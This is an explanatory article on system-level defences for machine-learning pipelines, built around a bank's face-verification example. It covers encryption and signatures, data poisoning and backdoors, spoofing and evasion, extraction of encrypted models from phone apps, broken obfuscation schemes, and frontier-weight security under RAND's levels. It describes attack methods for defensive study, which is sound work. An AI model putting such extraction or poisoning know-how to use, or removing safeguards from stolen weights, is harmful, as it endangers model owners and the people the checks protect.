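# System-level defences for machine-learning pipelines: encrypted storage, anti-spoofing and continuous learning

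## What these defences protect and where attackers stand

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers on those examples, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In use, the model is one part of a larger system. Cameras or forms deliver its inputs, files hold its weights and training data, other software acts on its outputs, and engineers occasionally replace it with a newer version. An attacker can target any of these parts. System-level defences are protections that engineers add to the model's storage, inputs, monitoring and updates without changing its training objective or architecture.

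A bank might let people open an account through a phone app that asks for a photograph of an identity document and then a selfie. One model compares the two faces, and another judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. Attempts to fool such checks are common. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports in its survey of attacks on machine learning that ID.me, which checks identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, showed pictures of someone else or used deepfakes, which are synthetic images or video of a real person. The New Indian Express (2026), in *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, reported that India's home ministry had urged financial firms to immediately strengthen their checks on new customers.

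### What encryption, hashes and signatures establish

The bank needs two properties that security engineers treat separately: confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read something, and integrity, which means that only authorised people can create or change it. A third property, availability, means that the service keeps running. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* applies these terms to training data and models as well as to customer records. An attacker who reads the bank's weights can take as long as they like to find a picture that the model gets wrong, while one who changes the weights can make the model accept a chosen face. A tool that prevents one of these attacks may not prevent the other.

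Data also has three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use while a processor computes with it.

Encryption scrambles data so that it can be read only with the right key, which is a secret number. The usual standard is AES-256, whose keys are 256 bits long. That allows about 10^77 different keys, too many to try, so a sensible attacker looks for where the key is stored. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by security agencies from four countries, recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. Protecting data during processing is the hardest, because a processor normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can compute with them. Trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, are designed to reduce this exposure.

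Encryption hides a file's contents but does not by itself show whether the file has been altered. Several common methods combine each bit of the file with one bit of a stream that the computer derives from the key. If an attacker flips a bit in the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted one. An attacker who knows the file's layout can therefore change a weight of 0.8 to −0.8 by flipping its sign bit, even without being able to read the bank's weights. Newer methods add a check value that exposes such tampering. An attacker may still be able to replace the file with last year's encrypted model, which passes the check because it was once the genuine file.

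A hash reveals whether a file has been altered. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The bank's engineers can record the hash of an approved model and check the model against it each time it loads. This works only if the attacker cannot change the recorded hash, since someone who can replace both the file and the hash will go undetected.

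Digital signatures remove that weakness. The engineer who approves the model signs it with a secret private key, and any machine can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. The NSA guide recommends signing the original training data and having whoever revises it sign the revision.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved these exact bytes, but not that the contents are correct. If a contractor slips mislabelled photographs into the bank's training set before anyone signs it, the signature will still verify. Content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture came from and who edited it, have the same limit. According to the NSA guide, they help people judge authenticity but do not settle whether the content is true.

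### The bank's model from first photograph to retraining

During data collection, the bank gathers faces, identity documents and labels that mark each past session as genuine or fraudulent. Encryption and access controls help protect the photographs from thieves. An attacker who wants to get past the identity check later would rather add to the collection to poison it, which means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In one form of poisoning, the backdoor, the model works normally until it meets a particular trigger, so the bank would see good results in routine tests. NIST cites researchers who poisoned face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

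The defences at this stage are records of where each item came from, hashes taken on arrival, and statistical filters that remove odd-looking examples. Hashes catch changes made after collection but miss data that was already bad when it arrived. NIST reports that filters work less well against a small, careful insertion than against an attacker who controls a fairly large share of the data.

During training, the data and the half-finished weights are both in use. An attacker with a foothold can alter the training code, or an outside software library it depends on, without needing access to the data. The bank can isolate the training machines, restrict who may change the code, and check the dataset's signature before each run. If the database fails this check, the NSA guide says to abort the training and audit the whole database.

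**Storage.** The finished model is a file, often small compared with its training data. Encryption protects it from theft as long as the key is stored elsewhere, and a signature keeps it from being replaced unnoticed.

**Deployment.** The bank can put the model inside the app or keep it on its own servers. If the model is in the app, its file and whatever is needed to decrypt it are on a phone that the attacker may own. If it is on a server, the bank keeps the file, but outsiders can still send the model pictures and study its answers. In model extraction, the attacker collects many of these inputs and outputs and trains a substitute on them to copy the model's abilities. *Security and Privacy* reports that few cases have been publicly confirmed. Its closest example is from 2011, when Google planted fake results for nonsense search terms and found the same results on Microsoft's search engine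 some weeks later.

Limiting queries helps here, as does returning a bare pass or fail instead of a precise score. Both measures also slow an attacker who only wants one wrong answer. According to NIST, an attacker who can only query the model typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to find a misleading input with recent methods. A check that locks after five failures allows far fewer. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed products with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with full knowledge of the software and the weights. They recommend lockouts for this reason. However, a per-account limit is weaker against an attacker with many accounts.

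Police say that a man arrested in Spain made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks at a company that issues digital certificates (SC Media, 2026, *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity*). He allegedly used more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities.

**Input.** The suspect in the Spanish case allegedly used face-changing software, altered photographs and a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of genuine documents. This is spoofing, which means presenting a false source to a sensor or an identity check. Spoofing is older than most of the research on attacking models. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace that research to work on spam filters in 2004 and note that other researchers had already fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material.

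Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The standard example for faces is a pair of printed spectacle frames whose pattern makes a recognition system take the wearer for someone else. The two attacks can overlap, but the spectacles work by causing an error in the face-matching model. A good deepfake of the real customer causes no such error, because the face on the screen does match the document. The source of the image is false, and a better matching model would not help with that, so the bank needs a separate check that a live person is there and that the picture really came from the phone's camera.

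Alongside these checks, anomaly detection flags sessions that depart from a model of normal behaviour, such as those in which one device opens accounts under a dozen names. The Spanish scheme failed more simply, when the face-changing software stopped working for a moment and the camera captured the man's own face.

**Retraining.** The bank's model goes out of date even if nobody attacks it. Customers buy phones with different cameras, the government redesigns the identity card, and new deepfake tools leave different traces from the ones in the training data. Such change over time in the data a model receives is called concept drift. Continuous learning addresses it by regularly updating the deployed component on newly collected data.

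Each update gives attackers another chance to poison the model. Suppose a fraudster with a silicone mask passes the check and the bank logs the session as genuine. The next training set then contains a mask labelled "live face". The NSA guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be hostile. That seems reasonable if the attacker is careless, but unsafe if the attacker is patient enough to make changes slowly. NIST describes a patient attack on detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on data from normal running because the readings wander over time. An attacker can feed in signals from corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that a later attack looks ordinary. New data therefore needs the same checks as the original data, and somebody has to test the updated model before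 it replaces the old one.

### Guarding the model or changing it

Much academic work on this problem instead changes the learning algorithm so that the model itself resists attack. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which engineers generate inputs that fool the current model, label them correctly, add them to the training data, and repeat as the model improves. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have held up, along with methods that can prove a model's answer will not change when the input is altered slightly.

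The method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires much more computing. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that it would work well if engineers knew all future attacks in advance, which they do not. Defences in this field generally have a poor record. NIST mentions one research team that circumvented 13 of them.

Evtimov and colleagues object more fundamentally. Most of this research assumes an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, but they argue that the likely attackers of real products often cannot make such changes and are not limited to them. Evidence from a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) supports them. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images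 without needing any mathematics. The ID.me attempts, which used masks and borrowed photographs, look similar.

Evtimov and colleagues also argue that models are slow to update because other software comes to depend on their exact outputs. If the bank stores a numerical summary of each customer's face, a retrained model may produce summaries that no longer match the stored ones, and the bank has to run both versions side by side until it has converted its records. Evtimov and colleagues saw such delays leave known weaknesses open for long periods. They found it quicker to leave the main model alone and surround it with separate defences that engineers could patch in a short time. They base this on experience with products they do not name and give no measured comparison, though the mechanism is plausible.

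The argument's weak point is that the guard is often a learned model too. Evtimov and colleagues admit that models for rejecting invalid inputs were more brittle than the models they protected, and NIST cites a study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. An attacker now has to fool both the face matcher and the liveness check with the same video, which is presumably harder, but nobody had established how much harder when Evtimov and colleagues wrote. The two approaches are compatible, so the bank could also use adversarial training on its liveness check.

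### Why most alarms are false

A signature check gives a definite answer. A detector that learned from examples is wrong at some rate, and when attacks are rare even a low rate causes trouble. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine cases that a detector wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it wrongly passes. (Standards for face checks have their own names for these errors.)

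Suppose the bank's app handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine sessions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are attacks, d the share of attacks caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). With p this small, that share depends mainly on f. Raising d to 100% without changing f would still leave it under 1%, while cutting f to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the bank could flag only about one genuine customer in 10,500.

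*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to intrusion-detection software. Its example was a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the software flagged all 20 of those records, it could raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system that did much worse. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants.

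The 1% in the bank example is typical of intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raise around one false alarm per 100 genuine events, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. Face checks are a different task and may do better or worse.

Published test results can hide the problem. If a laboratory tries the bank's detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 genuine sessions, the detector will raise 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, and the laboratory can report that 99% of alarms are real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught), but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain a higher proportion of attacks than real life does. That proportion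 also varies in real life. If a wave of fraud made one session in 100 an attack, nearly half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

How much this matters depends on what the bank does with an alarm. Refusing every flagged customer would turn away 9,999 honest people to stop 95 attacks. Sending every alarm to a human reviewer, at three minutes each, would take about 500 hours. Asking flagged customers to repeat the check in a different way would be much less of a burden, but it works only if the second check does not fail on the same fakes as the first.

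## Encrypted models inside phone apps

A liveness check that runs inside a bank's app responds faster than one on the bank's servers, copes better with a poor connection and keeps the customer's video off the network. Developers seem to prefer running the check on the phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) found 872 Android apps with on-device liveness detection, but no security-critical uses among 1,341 apps that called cloud models from Google, Amazon or Baidu.

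Attackers can install the app too, so many developers encrypt the model file. Sun and colleagues measured how often developers did this and how well it worked. Later papers still use the study as a baseline, although the apps it examined are now more than five years old.

### How many apps encrypted their models

The researchers downloaded 46,753 apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software searched each app for machine-learning frameworks (the code libraries that load and run models) and for files that looked like models. It found 1,468 apps with a model on the phone. The true number is probably higher, because the software missed 30 apps that relied on obscure frameworks in a trial on 219 apps known to use machine learning. Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone could unpack the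 app and copy them.

Sun and colleagues had to recognise encrypted files without having the keys, and for this they used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a file's contents are. A file is a sequence of bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A file's entropy ranges from 0, if it repeats one value throughout, to 8, if it uses all 256 byte values equally often. Good encryption produces output that looks random, so encrypted files score very close to 8. Ordinary model files are more regular and typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set their threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files by file type, because those can also score near 8. When they examined 23 of the Google Play apps that the test had marked as encrypted, they found that two did not use encryption.

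Among apps with on-device models, 26% of those on Google Play encrypted them, against 59% on the Chinese store Tencent My App and 66% on another Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant. Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers were more aware of model theft or faced more of it. Many of these developers may also have bought models that were already encrypted, without ever deciding to encrypt anything themselves. More than 79% of apps built with the toolkit of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells ready-made face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps built with TensorFlow, Google's general-purpose framework.

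### Why the encrypted models leaked anyway

The app has to decrypt its model into memory before running it. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, take full control of the operating system and read the app's memory. Hiding the key better would not help much, because the decrypted model would still be in memory.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 82 apps, spending up to two hours on each and using a deliberately simple tool. They never got the model to run in most of the apps, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. The model did run in 29 apps, and they recovered a decrypted copy from 18 of those, or 62%, although the paper gives 66% and the rows of its results table add up to 19 of 30. The exact percentage matters little because the sample was small and partly chosen for popularity. The researchers attribute the 11 failures to the limits of their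 tool, so a more determined attacker would presumably have done better.

In 12 of the 15 cases the paper lists, the app left the decrypted model intact in memory after using it. The researchers also recovered what they needed from a lending app that encrypted its identity-card model twice, and from a malware detector that encrypted the description of its model's inputs instead of the model.

Because many developers buy from the same few suppliers, a leak from one app exposes others. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. By matching file hashes, Sun and colleagues worked out that the models they had recovered from 18 apps affected 347 of the 866 apps with encrypted models (40%). Including the 602 apps that used no encryption, a moderately skilled person could copy models from 949 of the 1,468 apps (65%).

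Some of the leaked models were liveness checks. The paper lists one representative model for each of 15 apps, and two of these are liveness models, including one from an app with 300 million downloads. Most of the others detect faces, track them or apply camera filters. More liveness models may have leaked, since most of the apps contained several models. The most widely shared encrypted model in the collection, found in 81 apps, was also a liveness check.

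A fraudster with a copy of the bank's liveness model can test masks and videos at home without triggering the lockout after five failures. Sun and colleagues did not carry out this attack, and a fake that fooled the model would still have to get past the face matcher and any other checks. Even so, the bank should assume that attackers can study whatever it puts in the app.

The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of these said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of the two was waiting for better hardware.

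### Measurements since 2021

In *DEMISTIFY* (2024), Ren and colleagues built a more capable tool for finding and reusing models in apps, and concluded that developers' protections were still insufficient. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026), a paper on a different Android weakness, gives their count as 82.7% of 1,511 apps. That is worse than the 65% above, but Ren and colleagues used different apps and a different tool, and did not measure quite the same thing, so the higher figure does not show that protection declined.

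A little evidence points in the other direction. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried the 2021 method on several apps with encrypted models and found that it failed on nearly half of the models. Some apps used decryption code that the method did not recognise. In other cases the recovered file lacked the description of its inputs and outputs, but the researchers found a way round that.

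The newest count covers Apple's own software, not apps from its store. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of them (32%). The rest are not necessarily encrypted, because the test for compiled models looked for weights stored as full-precision numbers and would miss a model that stores them in a more compact form.

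Apple seems to put more effort into preventing tampering than into secrecy. An iPhone checks at startup that its system files are the ones Apple approved, but Agyemang and colleagues observed no further check when a model loads. On a virtual iPhone whose protections they had disabled, they changed 16 bytes in a model that predicts the user's interactions, and its answer flipped on seven of eight test inputs. An attacker would need control of the startup process to do this to a real phone, and could then do much other harm. The team did not report this finding to Apple, which declined three other reports from them, saying the problems did not cross a security boundary.

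Android's system software has had a similar problem. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes extracting a model from the storage of an Android system service and explains why encryption alone would not have prevented the extraction.

### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the decrypted model where even the phone's owner cannot read it, which addresses the weakness that the 2021 study exposed. The usual TEE on phones is Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world for sensitive code.

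The secure world was not designed for large models. Wu and colleagues, in *FlexServe* (2026), ran Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a phone-class processor. The model took 1.94 seconds to produce its first word fragment in the normal world, where it could use the AI chip, and 30.06 seconds in the secure world, where it could not. The weights also need 7.5 GB of memory, while TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks, so the phone cannot easily move memory between the model and other apps.

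Newer designs let the secure world use the AI chip. *TZ-LLM* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the chip's driver in two. The larger part, which includes scheduling, stays outside the TEE, and a small trusted part handles the data and verifies the outside part's work. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for AI on phones, reports that this adds 5.2–28.3% to the time to the first word fragment and 1.3–4.9% to the time for the text after that. At worst, this would add about half a second to the 1.94 seconds above.

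A liveness model is far smaller than a language model. The recovered models that Sun and colleagues list ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, so speed and memory should be lesser obstacles for the bank. Getting access to the TEE is harder. According to the Huang review, each model format, framework and chip needs its own support, so phones still lack a widely adopted way for ordinary developers to run models in a TEE. Servers are further ahead because some offer confidential virtual machines, which do not exist on phones.

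A model that runs entirely inside a TEE still answers queries, so attackers can still use model extraction and trial and error. Isolation also does not automatically hide physical traces. The same review cites researchers who worked out a model's structure from a phone's power consumption, and others who inferred both structure and weights from a running model's use of the processor's cache. Designers of TEE schemes often exclude such attacks from the protection they claim.

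### Splitting the model

Many researchers have tried to get most of the protection with less overhead by keeping only part of the work in the TEE. *TensorShield* (2025) shields only a model's critical weights and leaves the rest exposed, so its security depends on picking the right weights. According to the Huang review, it protects a model almost as well as a full TEE and runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE methods, after 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the hardware.

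In a second approach, the TEE disguises the weights and sends them to the phone's graphics chip, which the attacker can observe. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies an input X by a table of weights W. The TEE turns W into a disguised table W̃, the chip computes XW̃, and the TEE converts the result into XW.

The TEE can disguise W very strongly by adding a table R of random numbers to it and later subtracting XR from the chip's result. However, R is as large as W, so computing XR takes as long as computing XW, and the TEE gains nothing by using the chip. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and X is a single row, each product takes a million multiplications.

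Practical schemes therefore use disguises that take little computation to remove. The TEE can shuffle the columns of W, which takes no arithmetic to undo, or multiply each column by a secret number, which takes 1,000 divisions to undo. It can also alter a few entries or add a low-rank table, whose columns are all weighted sums of a few secret columns. With two secret columns, removing that disguise takes about 4,000 multiplications.

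A disguise that takes little computation leaves a pattern. If a column contains the numbers 3 and 4 and the TEE doubles them, the result is 6 and 8. Drawn as arrows on a graph, both columns point the same way. Companies often make a private model by training a public one further on their own data, which turns most of the arrows only slightly. In 2025 Wang and colleagues used this similarity to match disguised columns with public ones, and broke five schemes. They proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, that also adds a different multiple of one secret column to every column, so that the arrows turn. According to the Huang review, its overhead is 46% compared with splitting the model without any disguise.

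In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak was introduced, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to break it. An attacker can find the secret column by analysing all the disguised columns together, because each has been shifted along the same line. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues removed the secret column and rebuilt the private models without querying them. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4–99.5% of test inputs.

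ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be very hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten their scheme to resemble Learning with Errors, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. Adding more secret columns weakens the attack, but each extra column gives the TEE more to compute. On one text classifier, agreement with the original model fell from 96% with 64 secret columns to 48% with 512.

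A month later Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the problem was more general. They examined seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, and found that any combination of their disguises can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S alters a few entries, L is the low-rank addition, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. None of these operations mixes the original columns with one another, and S and L cover too little to conceal their directions. An attack on the general formula therefore threatens the whole family. It needs several differently disguised copies of the same weights, plus labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

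Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. Their attack, built for the older schemes, did no better against it on average than an attack limited to querying the model. They tested no other attack and do not claim that the disguise is secure in general, which seems wise given how ArrowCloak fared. Both of the 2026 attacks start from a known public model, so training a model from scratch would at least deny attackers that reference, though at much greater expense.

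### Obfuscation, authorisation and watermarks

Most developers cannot use a TEE yet, so researchers have also looked for protections that work in ordinary software. Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand, for example by renaming its parts and inserting extra layers. The Huang review reports that one such tool, ModelObfuscator, slowed models by only about 1% but used around 20% more memory and added between 3 and 60 megabytes to the app. Its creators later found that an attacker who watched the model run could get past it. Their next tool, DynaMO, cut the share of weights that such an attacker recovered from 99% to 53%, but used 28% more memory. Recovering half of the weights still gives an attacker a good start, and an attacker who only wants to run the model may not need to understand it.

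Another form of obfuscation turns the model into program code, so that there is no separate model file to copy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, tested how well compiling a model into machine code hides it. They used a language model to help interpret the code and recovered nearly identical models from 88 compiled programs. They had less success with eight programs whose weights the compiler had rounded to save space, rebuilding models that behaved similarly to the originals, with an average accuracy of 72%.

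Authorisation ties a model to its app. MMGuard scrambles some of the weights so that they work only with a key derived from the app's signature, and it compares the model's hash with a stored value before use. It therefore guards against tampering as well as theft. According to the Huang review, MMGuard adds an average of 449 milliseconds to startup and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. But the checks run on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can alter the code that performs them. In 2021, some commercial toolkits had a cruder version of this problem. They verified a licence before decrypting the model, but developers shipped the licence file inside the app, and Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies were using the same licence file.

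Watermarking helps a model's owner prove theft but does not prevent it. The owner changes the model slightly so that it gives prearranged answers to secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that an app store could watermark models for developers who lack the expertise, and they successfully watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps. According to the 2026 review, accuracy can fall by as much as 12.76% when the store does not have the model's list of labels, and a thief may disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format.

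A watermark may help SenseTime sue a competitor, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from studying a stolen liveness check in private. It might even add a risk, since watermarking uses the same technique as planting a backdoor and the secret inputs would be worth stealing.

Research on defences for models on phones has focused more on model theft than on inputs designed to fool the model. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that half of the proposed defences concern theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern inputs designed to fool the model, but they found no defence paper specific to on-device models that addresses such inputs. The bank can still use general methods such as adversarial training before it releases the app.

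## Frontier model weights in the data centre

A developer that does not release its model can keep the weights on machines it controls. The leading American developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, mostly work this way. Customers send text to a server and get text back while the weights stay in the data centre, so a thief has to break in or get help from an insider.

The file is worth considerable effort to steal. In a study of how to prevent weight theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026),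 a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy.

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking encryption. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

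### Who can ask for the key

Suppose a laboratory's model fills 2 terabytes, stored in 1,000 pieces. The storage software generates a random 256-bit data key for each piece and encrypts the piece with it. It then sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it. The module encrypts the data key with the master key, a step called wrapping, and returns the wrapped key. The software saves the wrapped key next to the encrypted piece and erases the unwrapped data key.

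If W is a piece of the weights, D its data key and M the master key, the disk ends up holding only

E_D(W) and E_M(D)

where E_D means encryption with the key D. Someone who steals the disk cannot recover W without D, or D without M, and M is inside the module.

To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data keys to a key service, the software that controls access to the module. The service checks the server's identity against a list of approved servers. If the server is on the list, the module unwraps the keys, and the server uses them to decrypt the weights in its own memory.

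The extra layer makes the keys easier to manage. The laboratory can replace its master key by rewrapping 1,000 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 32 kilobytes in all, without re-encrypting the 2 terabytes of data. It can cut off a server by removing one entry from the list, and the service can log every request. But replacing the master key doesn't protect data encrypted with a data key that an attacker has already copied.

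The module also cannot check what a server will use a key for. An attacker who takes over an approved server receives the data keys, so in practice the list of approved servers matters more than the strength of the encryption. The list may include servers that answer customers, training machines, and tools for testing and backup. Administrators who can edit the list are especially attractive targets because they can add a machine to it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by putting different people in charge of storage and keys, and by requiring a second person to approve each change.

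*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA and agencies from four allied countries published in April 2024, recommends aggressively isolating weight storage. Its examples are a protected vault, a separate and highly restricted part of the network, and a hardware security module. These modules are designed to hold cryptographic keys, so for weights that take up several terabytes, the last option presumably means storing their encryption keys in the module. The guidance also recommends hardening the interfaces through which software reads the weights and disabling hardware connections that the machine does not need. These measures are sensible, but the guidance does not specify how much isolation is enough against which attacker. The NSA's 2025 guide to data security covers encryption and signatures in more detail, but it is mainly about data rather than weights.

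### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study is the best-known attempt to define how much security model weights need. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
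|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

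Encrypting the stored file stops only a few of the 38 attacks RAND lists, mainly those that involve stealing a disk or intercepting a transfer. Someone who runs code on an approved server or uses an engineer's credentials may get the decrypted weights. RAND therefore treats encryption as one measure among many. Its priorities include keeping copies on a small number of well-guarded systems, reducing the number of people with access, hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins, and protecting weights while the processor is using them.

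RAND considers weights easier to protect than some of a laboratory's other secrets. Many researchers need to know a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Weights are too large to memorise. Most people who use them also only need to send inputs and receive outputs, so a laboratory can give them an interface that does not allow copying.

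The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom were senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, and asked them how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores are rounded averages. RAND included an attack if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The list is therefore a good checklist, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory meeting a given level would stop the attackers in that row of the table.

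### A draft standard for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what the top level, SL5, might require in practice. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks the heads of information security at OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, and the deputy head at Anthropic, but cautions that this does not amount to endorsement.

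Under the draft, a laboratory would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. The enclaves would sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world, so the arrangement does not suit a model that answers the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a model that a company uses internally, for example to automate its own research.

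The most distinctive requirement is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If S is the size of the weights and B the permitted outbound rate, copying them out takes at least

T = S / B

A 2-terabyte file of model weights crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 160 seconds. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would stretch that to 23 days, while still allowing about 250,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each. The limit helps even if nobody notices the theft straight away. But a thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the size would take about six days. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on specific limits, and they acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people need.

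The same limit would make it harder to train one model across several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and any larger transfer between enclaves has to be made on encrypted disks. According to the draft, training across sites might be infeasible under this rule. One suggestion in the draft, labelled speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

For ordinary encrypted links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It also calls for each AI chip to store its own keys where the server's operating system cannot read them, which would reduce the risk that remains if an attacker gets control of an approved server. Other rules cover electromagnetic shielding around the racks and ban wireless devices in sensitive rooms.

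Current chips do not meet the standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the server's main processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to enforce both itself. Thiergart and colleagues also describe an attack that signed code would not prevent, in which a hostile server runs small, individually permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. As possible remedies, they mention having the chip verify the whole sequence or permitting only larger blocks of code that someone has checked in advance. They list the feasibility of such mechanisms for real workloads as an open question.

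### What laboratories say they have reached

Public statements from laboratories are hard to match to RAND's table. In May 2025 Anthropic put into effect its ASL-3 security standard, with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and early limits on outbound data. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target it, as well as insiders with continuing access to systems that handle weights, so the standard seems to have fallen short of RAND's SL3 on insiders. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels directly, but to recommend security for models with certain dangerous abilities, not to describe what the company had achieved.

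No laboratory could plausibly claim SL5 yet, given that the task force hopes to make it achievable in two or three years' time.

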